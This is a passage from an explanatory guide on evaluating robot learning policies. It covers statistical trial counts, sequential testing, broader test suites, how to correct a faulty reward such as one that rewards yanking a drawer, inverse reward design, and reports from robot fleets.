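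Many robot comparisons involve smaller gaps than this. *Physical AI* calculates that an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent requires about 356 trials per policy. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) says that robot evaluations often have only 10 to 60. An improvement of 5 or 10 percentage points over 20 trials is therefore very weak evidence that one reward is better than another. Readers can't always check the number of trials, because many papers leave it out. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands gave the number behind a reported rate.

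One way to save trials is to stop once the evidence is strong enough, but checking an ordinary test after every trial produces too many false alarms. Snyder and colleagues use a rule that avoids this. A score starts at 1, and the team runs the old and new policies in pairs. After each pair, it multiplies the score by

1 + ξ × (new policy's result − old policy's result)

ξ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much each pair counts. With ξ fixed at 0.5, the score grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, and halves when only the old one does. The team declares the new policy better if the score reaches 20. If it isn't better, the chance of ever getting there is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. Eight wins with no losses would be enough. The real method adjusts ξ as results come in, and it needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than standard tests.

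The results can also be progress scores from 0 to 1, which often distinguish policies in fewer trials than success labels do. But those scores should come from people or sensors, because scores from the reward model used in training would bring that model's mistakes into the comparison.

All these calculations assume independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, runs jobs one after another without resetting the scene, so an early mistake can affect later jobs. The paper therefore says that the whole run is usually the unit to count. Alternating between policies, as Luo and colleagues did on their Franka arm, also helps because a loosening gripper or fading daylight then affects them all equally.

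Simulation can supply more trials, but a policy's success rate in simulation may differ from its real one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and get a valid confidence interval for real performance.

### Test more than completion

A success rate from the training setup covers only a small part of what people want. For the drawer robot, a fuller evaluation might look like this:

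| Test | What changes | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Nothing | Success under the written criterion, and time taken |
| Distractors | The top drawer starts ajar, and a mug stands near the handle | Wrong-object failures and contact with the mug |
| Changed instructions | The scene is the same, but the robot has to open the top or bottom drawer | Whether the robot opens the drawer named |
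| Bystanders | A padded dummy arm enters the robot's path | Closest distance, speed and contact force |
| Manner | People watch paired videos without knowing which policy made them | Which attempt they would rather have in their kitchen |

Varying the instructions in a test is easy and can show whether the robot follows them. A robot that always opens the middle of three drawers scores 100 percent if every instruction names that drawer, but 33 percent if the instructions name each drawer equally often.

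The team should report results for each type of trial separately. A robot that succeeds in 95 percent of ordinary trials and 35 percent of trials with changed instructions averages 65 percent, which hides that it mostly ignores the instructions. The team should also decide before testing which results would rule out using the robot, because a bad result is easier to excuse once they have seen it.

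Published evaluations include some of these practices. *ScaleEvals* (2026) tests five general policies on real robots with five to seven objects per scene. It also uses exclusion zones and limits on speed and force, which make testing safer. But a test that keeps people away can't show how the robot behaves near them, which is why the dummy arm is useful.

*Rollout then Recycle* (2026) labels attempts as successful, suboptimal or failed, which separates clumsy successes from clean ones. Its 3,718 labelled episodes consist of 600 human demonstrations and 3,118 attempts by seven policies on 12 tasks. A team that keeps labelled rollouts like these from its evaluations can also test its next reward on real failures.

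### When the reward proves wrong

Suppose the reward is still rising, but a reviewer notices that the robot has started yanking the drawer. The team should:

1. **Stop training** and keep the rollouts, their scores and every saved version of the policy.
2. **Relabel the rollouts** with a corrected criterion.
3. **Revise the reward** and rescore the old rollouts. Yanks should now score below the behaviour they were replacing.
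4. **Return to an earlier policy**, usually the latest one with acceptable results on both the independent measure and the failure counts.
5. **Retrain**, including any value model, because its predictions still reflect the old reward.

It may be tempting to skip step 4 and continue from the latest policy. That can work, but a better reward may not undo a bad habit quickly. In the second drawer layout, the starting policy had already trained on scores from RoboReward and Robometer, and it opened the wrong drawer in 16.6 percent of rollouts. When Luo and colleagues trained it further on the simulator's measurement, success rose by 13.3 points, but wrong-object failures fell by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. (Some of that habit may have come from the demonstrations.)

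Sometimes rewording the reward model's instruction is enough. In the nut task, the vision-language model often reported success as soon as the robot picked up the nut. Gumbsch and colleagues cut 3 to 10 successful demonstrations into clips ending at different moments, so that most clips showed an unfinished task. A second model then rewrote the instruction 100 times, and the system kept each change that improved

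share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

Giving little weight to accepting finished clips penalizes false successes heavily. But the search can get stuck on an instruction that makes the model reject everything. That instruction scores 1.00, while one that makes the model accept every finished clip and reject 98 percent of unfinished ones scores only 0.99. The researchers therefore repeated the search from several starting points and kept the best result.

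The new instructions improved policy learning in simulation and also worked on a real robot putting a lid on a pot. But the clips come only from successful demonstrations, so this method probably wouldn't teach a model to reject the wrong drawer. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) finds that ready-made vision-language models judge fine-grained progress unreliably, and suggests that they have rarely seen how a particular policy fails. A team can supply those examples from its own failed rollouts.

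### Treat the written reward as evidence

A reward that works in every situation its designer considered can also fail in a new one. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt rather than grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer leaves it out of the reward. A robot that optimizes this reward as written may later drive through lava.

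Their alternative is to ask which true rewards could have led a sensible designer to write this one. If the true reward has weights w* on features such as dirt and grass, the probability of the designer writing weights w̃ is proportional to

exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

A higher β means a more reliable designer. The robot uses this formula to infer the likely values of w* from w̃. The training map contains no lava, so a lava weight of −10 would have produced the same behaviour there as a weight of 0 or +10. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about the true lava weight.

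Suppose the direct route crosses one square of lava and a detour loses 4 points. If those three lava weights are equally likely, their average is 0, and a robot that maximises the average still takes the direct route. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, −10 for the direct route and −4 for the detour, and takes the detour. In the paper's simulated grids, robots planning this way entered lava less often than literal ones, even in versions that gave them no direct indicator of lava.

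The same caution would make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that designers make simple, unsystematic mistakes. The method has to solve a planning problem explicitly, which is much harder for a real arm than for a robot on a small grid.

More importantly, inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in training, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps that assumption. If the reward already favours yanking in training, the method would treat that as evidence that people like yanking. Inverse reward design can therefore help when a new mug appears on the counter, but not when the reward was already faulty in training.

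A team can use the basic idea without the mathematics by listing the situations in which it tested the reward. If nobody tested the robot with a child in the room, the reward gives no reason to trust the robot in that situation, and the robot should stop or ask for help.

### What robot fleets disclose

Public evidence from large groups of robots tends to cover success rates more than rewards. Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (October 2026) reported on 96 real robots that learned from one another's successes. Its figures come from the research team, through an Infinigence AI release, and the robots weren't working for customers.

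According to the release, two robots that weren't used in training failed 15 times in 600 trials across five tasks, including folding clothes and packing phones. They beat the average of six human operators on every task. During training, 22 of the 96 robots broke down a total of 30 times, but the resulting downtime was only 1.3 percent of operating time.

The report also discloses that operators gave each attempt a yes-or-no label as feedback and reset the scene. It doesn't explain what counted as a success on each task or break down the 15 failures by type, so readers can't tell whether the robots ran out of time or damaged something. Physical Intelligence's report of a 13-hour espresso run is likewise a company's account of its own robots.

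For packing phones, the release reports 2 failures in 120 trials, which gives a 95 percent interval of 94 to 99.5 percent for the success rate. At the observed rate, a factory packing 10,000 phones a day would have about 167 failures. That would be a serious problem if the failures were cracked screens, but much less so if they were open boxes, which a worker can close in a few seconds each.
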